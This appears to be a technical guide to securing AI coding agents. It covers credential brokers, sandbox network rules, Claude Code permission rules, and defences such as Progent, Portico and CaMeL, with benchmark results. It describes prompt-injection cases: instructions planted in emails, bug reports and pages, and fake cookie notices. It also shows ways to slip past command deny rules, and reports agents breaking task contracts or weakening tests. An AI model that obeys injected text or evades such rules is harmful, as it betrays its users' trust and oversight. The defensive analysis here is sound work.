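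A developer can accidentally undo this protection by putting a GitHub token in the cloud environment's variables. Claude Code passes the token into the virtual machine unchanged, and every command there can read it. If the developer leaves the variable empty and the proxy is handling authentication, commands can read only the text `proxy-injected`.

As of September 2026, individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans could have Anthropic's proxy attach keys for other services in the same way. Team and Enterprise plans did not yet have this feature.

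### Removing or narrowing credentials

Codex's cloud version removes the developer's secrets before the agent starts, rather than using a broker. The secrets are still exposed during setup, when scripts have full internet access and could send them out immediately or save them to a file that the agent can read later. Setup scripts should therefore receive only the secrets that installation needs, such as a read-only password for a private package registry.

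When a credential has to be inside the sandbox, the developer can limit how long it works and what it allows. A short lifetime makes a stolen copy less useful, but a powerful token can still allow serious harm within a minute. Narrow permissions limit that harm for as long as the token works.

OpenAI's *Sandbox security* describes a key with narrow rights. The program that runs an agent's commands needs this key to connect its environment to OpenAI. Code written by the agent can read the key, but the key can't authorise any other action, and OpenAI tells developers to keep the more powerful application key outside the environment. 21st.dev's *Security & limits* describes a token that has narrow rights and is also short-lived. It expires before the sandbox can, and a thief could use it only to reach the company's credential proxy.

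| Arrangement | What code in the sandbox can copy | What it can do with the credential | What may stop working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary token in a variable | The full token | Anything the token allows, even after the session | Nothing |
| Short-lived, narrow token | A token that soon expires | A few permitted actions | Long tasks, unless something renews the token |
| Credential broker | A placeholder, or a credential for the broker only | Whatever the broker accepts, during the session | Protocols that the broker can't edit |
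| Secrets removed before the agent starts | Nothing, unless setup saved a copy | Nothing | Tests that need the real service |

For the shop, the tests should run without real credentials, and a broker should handle the push. If the broker doesn't support a service, the fallback is a narrowly scoped token.

### Cached web search

A coding agent often searches the web for an error message, and each page it reads may contain injected instructions. By default, Codex searches an index of web results that OpenAI maintains and does not open live pages. OpenAI says this reduces exposure to injected text from arbitrary live pages. The index may still contain a hostile page, and OpenAI says developers should treat the results as untrusted.

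Cached search also reduces leaks. When an agent opens a live page, the site's owner receives the requested address and any data in it. Reading a stored result avoids this because the agent doesn't contact the site. However, the index may be out of date and lack, for example, the documentation for a library released that morning.

Codex controls web search separately from commands' network access, so the agent can look up an error while tests remain offline. A developer can switch search to live pages or turn it off. Codex uses live results by default in full-access mode, so the agent is more exposed to hostile text when it has no sandbox.

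### Installing packages

Package installation is the most common reason to open the network, and it runs code from strangers. The safest sequence is to install all packages first and then cut the connection. Codex's cloud version does this in two phases. In Vercel Sandbox, a developer can install packages with the network open and then block all traffic without restarting. The harness should confirm that the change succeeded before it starts the agent.

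Anthropic's cloud environments use the same network access level for setup and for the work that follows. Package installation fails if that level blocks all traffic, so a session that installs packages usually keeps access to the registries afterwards. In Codex, an agent that needs another library partway through a task can't install it unless someone has enabled internet access.

Allowing a registry takes more than one rule. Python's installer finds packages through `pypi.org` but downloads most of them from `files.pythonhosted.org`, so the sample policy above would let it find those packages but not download them. Allowing both domains still lets in malicious packages. Magpie ignores Python packages published in the previous seven days, which gives others time to find problems. A similar rule for npm would have kept out the altered versions of Nx, because they were online only for hours.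 The rule also delays security fixes, so Magpie makes an exception for Claude Code and always installs its newest version.

Package caches can carry changes out of the sandbox. Magpie lets sandboxed commands write to these download caches because many installers won't run otherwise. It keeps a neighbouring folder of installed tools read-only, since the developer also runs those tools outside the sandbox.

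Some tools fail behind a proxy even when the rules allow the destination. Anthropic names Bun, a JavaScript package manager, as one that has trouble in its cloud sessions. On laptops, GitHub's command-line tool couldn't read its login inside Magpie's sandbox, so Magpie runs it outside, requires approval for commands that change anything, and forbids the command that prints the token. A program that checks links rejected the proxy's connections on a recent version of macOS, so Magpie set it to check only links between local files. Keeping a tool offline is safer where it can work that way, because a tool that runs outside the sandbox also bypasses the proxy.

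## How permission to use a tool is limited

A permission rule controls whether the harness may attempt a tool call. A sandbox and an egress proxy limit what a program can do once it is running. When the agent asks to run the shop's tests, the harness starts `pytest` only if the permission rules allow it, and the sandbox then limits which files `pytest` can open.

Permission rules apply to every tool, including the file tools and MCP servers that Claude Code's command sandbox does not cover. They can also distinguish between actions that need the same access. For example, a rule can allow downloading a library from GitHub but block pushing code to GitHub, even though both require a connection to `github.com`.

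Pirch and colleagues compare the model to an untrusted user of an operating system, its tools to system calls, and the harness to the kernel. The harness is a weaker safeguard than a kernel, however. All four agents they examined checked file access at the same privilege level at which they processed input, so a flaw in handling hostile text could also defeat the check.

Claude Code lets the sandbox replace some permission rules. According to Anthropic, sandboxed commands run without a prompt by default, even if a rule requires one before every shell command. Narrower rules, such as one requiring a prompt before `git push`, still apply.

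### Allow, ask and deny rules

Claude Code has three types of permission rule. An allow rule lets a matching call run without a prompt, an ask rule makes the harness stop for approval, and a deny rule blocks the call. The harness checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first rule that matches.

A deny rule overrides an allow rule, even when the allow rule is more specific. If a deny rule covers every command that starts with `aws`, Amazon's command-line tool, an allow rule for `aws s3 ls` has no effect, even though that command only lists stored files. Developers who want an exception have to narrow the deny rule. This is inconvenient, but it prevents anyone from bypassing a deny rule by adding an allow rule elsewhere.

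A deny rule that names a whole tool removes the tool from the model's context. A rule that denies only one kind of call leaves the tool in context and blocks that call when the model attempts it.

Permission rules can come from the organisation, the command line, the project, the developer's settings for that project and the developer's general settings. For most settings, one source overrides another, but according to Anthropic, permission rules merge, so a deny rule from any source overrides an allow rule from any other. A project can therefore tighten a developer's rules immediately, but its allow rules take effect only after the developer accepts a dialog that lists them.

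An organisation can set its rules through managed settings, which developers cannot override. One option makes managed settings the only source of permission rules, and another disables the mode that skips permission prompts. A developer's personal deny rules are less secure because, as of November 2026, an add-on the developer has installed can approve a call that those rules block, unless the computer has managed settings or the session uses a Team or Enterprise login.

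The permission mode determines what happens to a call that matches no rule. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before running most shell commands, but runs a built-in set of read-only ones, such as `ls` and `cat`, without asking. In the mode that skips prompts, an unmatched call usually runs. The same rules therefore work much like an allowlist in the first mode and a denylist in the second. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) cites Saltzer and Schroeder's advice that "the default situation is lack of access" and argues that coding agents routinely do the opposite.

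### A policy for fixing the login test

Suppose the shop keeps its application code in `src`, its tests in `tests`, its passwords in a file called `.env`, and the instructions for building and releasing the shop in `.github`. A Claude Code policy for fixing the login test could look like this:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": [
      "Bash(pytest tests/test_login.py)",
      "Edit(/src/**)"
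    ],
    "ask": [
      "Edit(/tests/**)",
      "Bash(git push *)"
    ],
    "deny": [
      "Read(./.env)",
      "Edit(/.github/**)"
    ]
  }
}
```

`Bash` is Claude Code's name for its shell tool. In a project's settings file, a path that starts with `/` is relative to the project folder when the developer starts the agent there. `**` matches everything below a folder.

The agent has to ask before it edits a test, because the quickest way to make a failing test pass is to weaken it. The rule for `.github` follows *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), which recommends deriving permissions from the developer's task. An agent asked to fix a failing test should not also get write access to the build pipeline.

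In Manual mode with the sandbox off, the policy has these results:

| The agent tries to | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Run `pytest tests/test_login.py` | It runs | The command matches an allow rule exactly |
| Run `pytest` | Claude Code asks | A rule without a star matches only one exact command |
| Edit `src/login.py` | It runs | An allow rule covers the folder |
| Run the login test and then `git push origin fix` in one command | Claude Code asks | The harness splits the command and checks each part |
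| Run `cat .env` | Claude Code refuses | The rule on reading also covers file commands that the harness recognises |
| Run the login test, which opens `.env` itself | It runs | The rule applies to the command and not to what the process does |

With the sandbox on, Claude Code adds the paths in the two deny rules to the limits on the running process, so the test in the last row can no longer open `.env`. Claude Code also stops asking for permission to run plain `pytest`.

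### Why a command's name does not determine its effect

A program's arguments can change what it does. For example, the file-search program `find` can also delete files or start other programs, so a general rule allowing `find` in Claude Code does not cover commands that do either. The developer can still approve an exact command that does so, provided it contains no asterisk (`*`).

A command's effect depends on configuration as much as on its arguments. `npm test` runs whatever script the project's `package.json` file assigns to it. If the agent may edit that file, a developer who has approved `npm test` has in effect approved any command. The folder also matters, because Git can run hooks from the repository it is working in. Claude Code asks for approval before running a command that changes folder and then runs Git, even if it would treat each part as harmless on its own.

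A name-based rule can also miss the command it is meant to catch, because most commands can be written in several ways. The policy above requires confirmation before `git push`, but Git accepts options before the word `push`, and the rule does not match commands that include them there. Claude Code handles some of the variation by removing prefixes on a fixed list, such as `timeout`, before comparing a command with the rules. Anthropic still warns that a deny or ask rule covers the form the model usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

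As with a sandbox's lists, gaps in allow rules are safer than gaps in deny rules. In Manual mode, a gap in an allow rule leads to an unnecessary prompt for the developer, whereas a gap in a deny rule may let a dangerous command run.

Allow rules become dangerous when they cover programs that run other programs. For example, `devbox run` executes a command in a project's development environment, so a rule that permits `devbox run` followed by anything permits every command on the machine, including one that deletes the whole project. Anthropic advises writing a separate rule for each inner command.

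### Narrow tools and rules on effects

One remedy is to replace the shell, where possible, with typed tools such as Edit, which are narrow and take each input separately. Claude Code's WebFetch tool, which retrieves web pages, receives the address as a separate input, so the harness can read the domain directly and compare it with a rule. A rule meant to limit `curl`, a common download program, to GitHub must match the address within a line of text. Anthropic lists several ordinary variations of the command that break such a rule, including placing an option before the address and storing the address in a variable.

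A typed tool doesn't restrict web access if the shell stays available, because the model can still download pages with `curl`. Anthropic suggests denying `curl` and similar programs, and adding the sandbox's network allowlist where the restriction must be enforced. Removing the shell would be stricter, but someone would have to build a tool for every other command the model needs.

The alternative is to keep the shell and judge each command by its effects. Before a command runs, a program can work out which files the command names, which servers it contacts and whether it changes packages or Git history. Portico, a research system described below, does this with a catalogue of known commands. It refuses commands it cannot classify or requires explicit approval for them. This analysis works for `git push` but not for `pytest`, whose effects depend on the test code.

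The operating system can apply rules to what a command does as it runs, rather than to the command's text. *ActPlane* (2026) proposes programmable rules at this level, meant to cover indirect execution as well as direct commands. If an agent writes a script that pushes code and then runs it, a rule on the command text can check only the script's name, but a rule in the operating system can apply to the process the script starts. However, the operating system has little information about the task, and a write to `src/login.py` is the same operation whether it repairs the login or adds a back door.

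For a software shop, typed tools suit the few actions with consequences outside the workspace, such as pushing a branch or commenting on a bug report. The shell can remain available for compiling, searching and testing, because the sandbox limits the damage those commands can do.

### Labels that MCP tools attach to themselves

Most MCP tools are typed, which should make them easy to control. The protocol also lets a server label its tools, for instance as read-only, possibly destructive, or safe to repeat. A harness could use these labels to run read-only tools freely and ask permission before running the rest.

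The server's author writes both the label and the code behind the tool. The label does not restrict the code, so a tool marked read-only can still delete records. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) counts tool descriptions and protocol metadata among the inputs that an attacker may influence, along with repository files and issue text. A label can also become wrong by accident. If a developer changes a tool for reading bug reports so that it marks each report as seen, and forgets to update the label, the tool is still labeled read-only even though it now changes data.

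A call can be harmful even if its read-only label is accurate. To search the shop's issue tracker, the agent has to send it a search phrase, and a hostile server could record whatever the phrase contains.

Tool names have the same weakness. Claude Code lets developers allow all tools from a named server whose names begin with `get_`, which usually means that they fetch data, but the server's author chose those names and they may not describe what the tools do. Claude Code ignores an allow rule with a wildcard unless it names the server, so the developer has to decide which server to trust. Rules for MCP tools in a settings file can name the tool but not restrict its inputs.

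A malicious server gains a lot by marking a dangerous tool as harmless but little by doing the reverse, so a harness can safely use a label that makes it more careful. Claude Code, for example, still prompts the user when an MCP tool is marked as requiring user interaction, even if one of the developer's hooks has approved the call.

The better way to make a tool read-only is to deny it write access. If the shop's issue-tracker server has a read-only token, the tracker will reject a deletion regardless of how the tool is labeled. The server still needs its own sandbox on the laptop.

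### Progent and policies that a model writes

The login policy fits one task and would hinder the agent if the developer asked for a new payment page. Most developers will not take the time to write a new policy for each request. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the policy and an ordinary program enforces it.

A Progent policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids one tool when its inputs meet certain conditions. A condition can require an input to equal a specific value, fall below a numeric limit, appear in a list, or match a text pattern. Forbid rules take precedence over allow rules, and Progent blocks any call that no rule covers. By default, it then sends the agent an error that gives the reason and suggests trying another tool or different inputs. A rule can also end the run or leave the decision to the user.

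The model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything from outside. It may propose changes as the agent learns more. A new policy *P′* is a narrowing if it allows nothing that the current policy *P* doesn't, or *A(P′)* ⊆ *A(P)*, where *A(P)* is the set of all tool calls that *P* allows. Any other change is an expansion. Progent checks each proposal with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. The solver looks for any combination of inputs that the new policy would allow and the current one would not. Progent applies narrowings automatically and holds expansions for approval.

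Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list requires posting a summary of recent mail to the user's own Slack account, so the policy-writing model proposes three more tools, and this expansion needs approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy narrows to messages addressed to that name. A later email contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if the model follows this instruction and proposes adding an email-sending tool, the solver classifies the change as an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

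People can also add fixed policies. For example, a company might forbid a tool for all tasks, and neither the model nor a lower-priority user could then allow it.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which injected text is meant to divert an agent from its user's task. Both the agent and the policy writer used GPT-4o.

| Arrangement on AgentDojo | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
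| No defence | 39.9% |
| The model's first policy, never updated | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

On ASB, a second benchmark of the same kind, the attack success rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent with automatic approval. Shi and colleagues report that agents succeeded at ordinary tasks about as often as before on both benchmarks. When they tried other models as the agent, task success without attacks held steady or fell slightly.

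Most of the improvement on AgentDojo came from the first policy, which the model wrote before it had seen any untrusted text. The headline figure of 1.0 percent comes from a setting that approved every expansion, so it does not measure the protection the solver adds. Refusing every expansion did slightly better against attacks, but an agent that can never gain a permission cannot finish a task like the to-do list. Only 6 percent of updates were expansions, so a person would have had few to review.

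*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) reviewed an earlier version of Progent and warned that hostile text in a tool's result might lead the update step to loosen the policy. The solver now detects that loosening, but someone still has to refuse it, which can be hard. In most of the failures on ASB, the attackers' tools had names and descriptions so close to those of legitimate tools that Shi and colleagues doubt a person could have told them apart without knowing beforehand which tools to trust.

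These results transfer only partly to coding. AgentDojo's tasks involve banking, Slack, travel and office work, where one tool usually performs one action. A coding agent's shell accepts whole commands, so a Progent rule for it would have to match command text and would have the weaknesses described above. Progent also has a version for users who cannot change the agent's code, which redirects the agent's traffic. That version does not protect built-in tools, which in many coding agents include the shell and the file editor.

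### Permission that ends when its reason ends

A permission can stop being appropriate soon after the developer grants it. In Claude Code, answering "Yes, and don't ask again" to a shell command saves a rule that applies to every future session in that repository, while approval for editing files lasts only until the session ends. The developer has to remember to remove a saved rule that is no longer appropriate. If they remove it during a session, the change applies from the next tool call.

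Santos-Grueiro uses the term "lingering authority" for permission that outlasts its purpose, and built Portico, a monitor between the model and its tools, to remove it. Portico takes its policy from a task contract, a file that lists what the agent may use at the start, what it may request later, what it may never use, and which events end a temporary permission.

Portico translates each tool call into a descriptor with six parts. In Santos-Grueiro's main example, the agent has to carry an optional timeout setting from one file, `src/api.py`, into another, `src/serialization.py`. When it reads the second file, the descriptor is:

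| Part | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The operation that the model calls | `read_file` |
| Privilege | The kind of access it needs | Read |
| Resource | The file, server or other thing affected | `src/serialization.py` |
| Effect | The type of side effect | Inspecting code |
| Intent | The part of the task that the call serves | Propagating the timeout |
| Phase | The current stage of the work | Patching |

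Portico checks the model's stated intent against the contract and the tool catalogue rather than accepting it as given, and takes the phase from its own records.

The descriptors fall into four nested sets. A descriptor is available if the harness has the tool it names. It is reachable if the sandbox and the rest of the system also let that tool access the resource. It is admissible if the contract also permits the call now or could permit it after a request. The innermost set contains the calls the agent can execute now.

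Before the agent has requested anything, four possible reads are classified as follows. The private key is an added example, which assumes that the sandbox blocks access to the home folder.

| File to read | Available | Reachable | Admissible | Executable now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A private key in the home folder | Yes | No | No | No |
| `notes/packaging.md` | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| `src/serialization.py` | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
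| `src/api.py` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A sandbox separates the private key from the other three files. An ordinary list of permitted files can also exclude the packaging notes. Neither usually distinguishes the last two rows, which differ only in time.

The example then runs from the first grant to its withdrawal:

1. The agent starts with access to `src/api.py`, its test file and the command that runs that test.
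2. The model tries to read `notes/packaging.md`. Portico refuses, because the contract forbids it.
3. The model requests access to `src/serialization.py`. The contract has a rule for this request, so Portico grants it and creates handles, which are references that each stand for one kind of access to one file. The request itself does not open the file.
4. On its next turn, the model uses the handles to read and edit the file.
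5. Portico runs the relevant tests and they pass. This event ends the grant, and Portico removes the handles from the options it gives the model.
6. The model tries an old handle again. Portico refuses the call before it can touch the file.

Each handle is a capability in the security sense, a checkable right to perform one kind of action on one resource. Programmers have used capabilities and expiring permissions for decades, as Santos-Grueiro acknowledges, but tying them to the turns of a coding agent is new.

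The passing tests close the grant because the monitor started them itself. The model can't close the grant by writing that it has finished, or reopen it by writing that it needs the file again. Reopening it requires a new event from a trusted source, such as a person's approval or the start of another stage of work.

Anything the model has read, such as the contents of `src/serialization.py`, stays in the conversation after its permission is revoked. Revoking permission therefore protects a file against later changes much better than it protects a secret the model has already read.

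### What revocation changed in the tests

Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that made the same grants at the same moments but never withdrew them.

| Attempt after the grant had ended | Allowed by Portico | Allowed without revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the file again | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Writing through an old handle, in a fixed script | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Changing a file or Git data, or using the network, with a live model | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

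In the ten runs, both versions completed the task and made the same decisions until the grant ended. Withdrawing permission therefore cost nothing there.

The comparison's perfect scores mainly confirm that Portico works as designed, since a system that never withdraws permission will allow it to be reused later. In the live cases, the model received a hostile instruction to reuse the permission, so the results do not measure how often an agent would do so in ordinary work.

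A broader set of tests placed tempting but forbidden resources near the task. The agent broke the contract in every run with full access, in 86 percent of runs with a coarse sandbox, in 82 percent with a fixed allowlist, and in none with Portico. But Santos-Grueiro used the same contract to control the agent and to score it, so the result shows that Portico enforced the contract, not that the contract was a good one. Santos-Grueiro scored the six scripted writes using a separate file that Portico never read.

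Portico also completed fewer runs in a set of small repair tasks, finishing 161 of 185, while the fixed allowlist and the coarse sandbox each completed 180. When there was no way to request more access, the success rate fell to 21 percent, because repairs often needed something outside their starting list. Some failures came from grants that were too narrow, and others from contracts that offered no way to request what the task needed.

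The results on real code were less clear. Santos-Grueiro wrote 14 contracts for copies of eight public Python projects, including Flask and Requests. In the main comparison, the agent completed all 14 tasks under every arrangement and never did anything forbidden, even with full access. In further runs, Portico succeeded in 31 of 42 cases, while a version without revocation succeeded in all 42. Some of the difference came from contracts that ended a permission too early and from models that failed to ask for it again.

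Hiding expired options from the model may matter less than refusing them. One variant showed the model a broad list of options but, like Portico, refused expired handles. Neither system let a forbidden action through. With the broad list, the model attempted more forbidden actions in one group of tests (84 against 67) but fewer in another (39 against 48).

Most of the tests used small, purpose-built repositories and one model, Qwen3-Coder 30B. Santos-Grueiro also ran three tasks with each of three newer models. Under Portico, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 completed all three tasks, and Gemini 3.5 Flash completed one. None of the nine runs involved a forbidden action, but nine runs are too few to estimate a failure rate.

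The guarantee also holds only if every call passes through the monitor. A running test accesses files without going through the monitor, so it could still read or change `src/serialization.py` after the grant had ended, unless a sandbox prevented it. If the harness runs several calls at once, Portico also has to check each handle immediately before the action. Otherwise, a call that it approved earlier could take effect after the permission had ended.

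### Who can write a contract for open-ended work

Portico's contract for the timeout task names the second file in advance. In ordinary programming, finding which files to change is often most of the work. A developer who could write an exact contract for the failing login test would probably already know why the test was failing.

Mistakes in a contract directly affect the result. When Santos-Grueiro removed the rule for requesting `src/serialization.py`, the agent could not finish the job. When the contract mistakenly allowed requests for the packaging notes, Portico granted them. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long contracts take to write or whether two authors would write similar ones.

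Templates can reduce the work. Eight templates covered the 70 tasks in Santos-Grueiro's controlled collection and reproduced 35 of 36 contract structures held back for testing. However, all of those tasks came from the same collection, and a real team's requests vary more. A repository's maintainers are well placed to write templates for recurring jobs, such as updating a package or repairing a test, because they know which files belong together and which control a release.

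A model can write policies for less predictable requests, as Progent's does. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that these policies usually come from a single, unchecked model response and carry no guarantee that they match what the user meant. Progent's solver can prove that a new policy allows more than the old one, but not that the first policy was right. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), manipulated text may request more than the user intended, and the permissions a task implies can be ambiguous. For example, "Clean up the repository" could mean reformatting the code or deleting old branches.

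Checks of this kind are especially hard to apply in software projects. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* points out that repository documentation often contains commands the agent may legitimately need to run. An instruction to install a package can be part of the setup guide or part of an attack, and the text may look the same in both cases. As of November 2026, nobody had tested whether such checks work in software repositories.

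Dividing a job among several agents raises the number of policies again. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) observes that a single policy for the task cannot give two agents different authority. If one agent reads the shop's bug reports and another edits the code, both would have permission to edit, though only the second needs it. The paper proposes attaching capabilities to each agent.

A policy that is too strict causes problems beyond the blocked call. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents under three increasingly strict levels of Linux restrictions. After a refusal, some agents tried again, others looked for another route and others gave up. Stricter rules did not lower performance evenly, and an agent's score without restrictions did not predict its score with them. A team therefore has to test a policy with the agent it uses. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI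 Agents* adds that evaluations should count wrongly refused calls, delays and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks, and that researchers have not agreed on how to do this.

For open-ended work, an agent should probably be allowed to read and edit ordinary code throughout the workspace, rather than only an exact list of files, because it needs to explore and these actions are easy to reverse. Tight, temporary permissions are justified for actions that are hard to undo or that reach beyond the task, such as pushing code, adding a package, changing the build pipeline or writing to a shared database. There are few such actions, and a team can name them without knowing where the bug is.

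The organisation can set fixed prohibitions for every task, while the maintainers write templates for common jobs. A model can propose further limits for a particular request, but expanding permissions requires a person's approval or a fixed rule that allows it. In the login example, the agent could search and edit `src` freely, but it could push only once and only to one branch.

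## Separating the model that reads untrusted text from the model that can act

Even under a tight permission policy, a stranger's text can influence what the model chooses to do. An agent allowed to edit `src` and push to one branch can still follow instructions in a bug report and push harmful code without breaking any rule. Splitting the agent into two models limits this influence. One model reads text from strangers, and the other decides what to do without receiving that text.

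*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the principle behind the split: once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they restrict what an agent can do instead of relying on the model to resist prompt injections.

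### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed an assistant with two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, carries out the tool calls and passes values between the models by name.

If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the controller fetches the email and stores it as `$VAR1`. The privileged model requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The quarantined model writes the summary, and the controller stores it as `$VAR2`. The privileged model then tells the controller to display `$VAR2`. The privileged model receives only the two variable names, so an instruction hidden in the email can't reach it. As an exception, Willison lets the controller pass on an answer from a fixed list, such as a category,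 after checking that the answer is on the list.

Willison called the proposal "pretty bad" because it makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text through defeats its purpose. The design also assumes that the user's request is safe. Developers often paste bug reports and error messages into their requests, which would pass a stranger's text directly to the privileged model.

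### How CaMeL works

The two-model design protects the plan but not the values it uses. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), which introduced Google DeepMind's CaMeL, illustrates this with a user who asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. The quarantined model extracts Bob's address and the document's name from the meeting notes. Text planted in the notes can make it return an attacker's address instead, and the privileged model's unaltered plan then sends the document there.

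CaMeL adds a record of where each value came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that the privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. A simplified program for Bob's document could be:

```python
notes = find_latest_meeting_notes()
name = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
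address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

1. The privileged model writes the whole program from the user's request alone, before anything opens the notes.
2. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, runs the lines in order. When a line puts a question to the quarantined model, the interpreter can insist on a particular form of answer, such as an email address.
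3. The interpreter attaches tags to each value, recording its source and who may read it. Since `address` comes from `notes`, it counts as untrusted too.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a rule. The rule for `send_email` might require a trusted recipient. If the user's rules already trust the address, the email goes out. Otherwise, the interpreter asks the user.

The planted text can change `address`, but it can't add a line to the program. CaMeL calls its tags capabilities, but they only describe data, whereas the handles in Santos-Grueiro's Portico grant access.

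The design also helps privacy, because the company that hosts the privileged model receives only the request. The quarantined model can be smaller and could run on the user's own machine. Willison considers CaMeL the first credible defence against injection that doesn't simply add more AI, but he worries about users having to write and maintain the rules.

### CaMeL's results on AgentDojo

Two studies reran CaMeL on AgentDojo, the benchmark Shi and colleagues used for Progent. *SecureClaw* (2026) compares CaMeL with Progent and with a new defence of the same name as the paper. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) compares CaMeL with an undefended agent.

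| Study | System | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* | CaMeL | 29.9% | 0% |
| *SecureClaw* | Progent | 60.8% | 3.8% |
| *SecureClaw* | SecureClaw | 60.8% | 0.6% |
| Hu and colleagues | No defence | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| Hu and colleagues | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed about half as many tasks as the other systems. The task score depends on the model and settings. Hu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, an inexpensive model from 2025, and gave CaMeL three attempts at each program instead of ten. They say this change lowered the score from the roughly 35 percent reported in the original paper.

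CaMeL also uses more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o, CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median task.

### Where the guarantee is weaker

Formal analysis supports the central claim. In the formal model of *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), an injection can't add a call to a two-model agent's plan. If values also have tags, a monitor can block a reply computed from private notes, whatever the quarantined model answers. The monitor blocks that reply even when nobody has attacked the agent, so it also prevents some legitimate work. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) rebuilds CaMeL's two-model design in a small formal language and reports that the paper's sample attack fails against it.

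CaMeL's code is less strict than the theory. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, repeats two criticisms from Garby and colleagues. The first is that the interpreter can miss a dependency when a program branches. Suppose a program sets `urgent` to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if a bug report mentions payments. If the report doesn't mention them, the second assignment never runs and `urgent` keeps its trusted tag, although its value depends on the report. The second criticism is that CaMeL retries after some failures, and the pattern of failures over many retries can reveal private information.

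A better interpreter could fix the missed dependency. Stopping an attacker from choosing among branches already in the plan is harder. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) calls this branch steering and studies it in agents that operate a desktop. The privileged model in these agents can't see the screen, so it has to write a branch for everything that might appear. CaMeL's AgentDojo programs averaged about 5 tool calls and 4 branches, while the desktop programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches. The agents kept up to 57 percent of the performance of frontier models, and stronger planning models did better.

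In one attack, an advertisement contained a fake cookie notice. The agent's plan already had a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues note that it is hard to write data rules for clicks because a click has no fixed meaning. Shell commands such as `pytest` pose a similar problem.

### Six patterns, and what they offer a coding agent

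Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to restrict an agent, including Willison's two models and CaMeL's program.

| Pattern | Restriction | What hostile text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results | Nothing, if it arrives in a result |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | The inputs to those calls |
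| Map-reduce | A separate model handles each document and returns a checked value, such as yes or no | The answer for its own document |
| Two models | The model with tools handles untrusted values only by name | The values |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program in advance | The values the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt once it has served its purpose | Whatever the system derived from the prompt |

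The paper compares three designs for a software engineering agent. The simplest asks the developer to confirm sensitive actions, such as installing a package or pushing a commit. Repeated confirmation is tiring, and it misses harm hidden in the code. A hijacked agent could add an import of a malicious package and leave the developer to install it when the build fails.

Another design allows only trusted documentation and code during sensitive actions, which greatly limits what the agent can do. The safest design, according to the paper, has a quarantined model convert untrusted documentation into a strictly formatted list of functions, with names limited to, for example, 30 characters. An injection is unlikely to survive the conversion, but the agent loses the explanations and examples that make documentation useful.

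IsolateGPT, which Wu and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, separates applications from one another. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a hub-and-spoke design that runs individual queries in isolated environments. This separation suits an assistant whose calendar and email rarely need each other's data. But a coding agent uses the bug report, the code and the shell for a single task, so text from the report has to influence the code.

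### Fixing a bug from a stranger's report

Suppose a stranger reports that the shop's login fails for email addresses with a plus sign. The developer asks the agent to fix the bug before the agent has opened the report.

| Step | Can the agent plan it in advance? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the report | Yes | The report's number, which the developer supplies |
| Find the faulty code | No | The symptoms in the report, then the contents of each file |
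| Write a test that reproduces the fault | No | The details in the report |
| Change the code | No | The cause that the agent finds |
| Run the tests | Yes | A fixed command |
| Try again after a failure | Only the fact that it may happen | The error message |
| Push the fix to a new branch | Yes | A repository and branch name chosen in advance |

The agent can plan the routine steps but not the ones that take skill. In an office task such as sending Bob his document, untrusted text supplies a value for a known action, whereas in programming it helps determine the next action.

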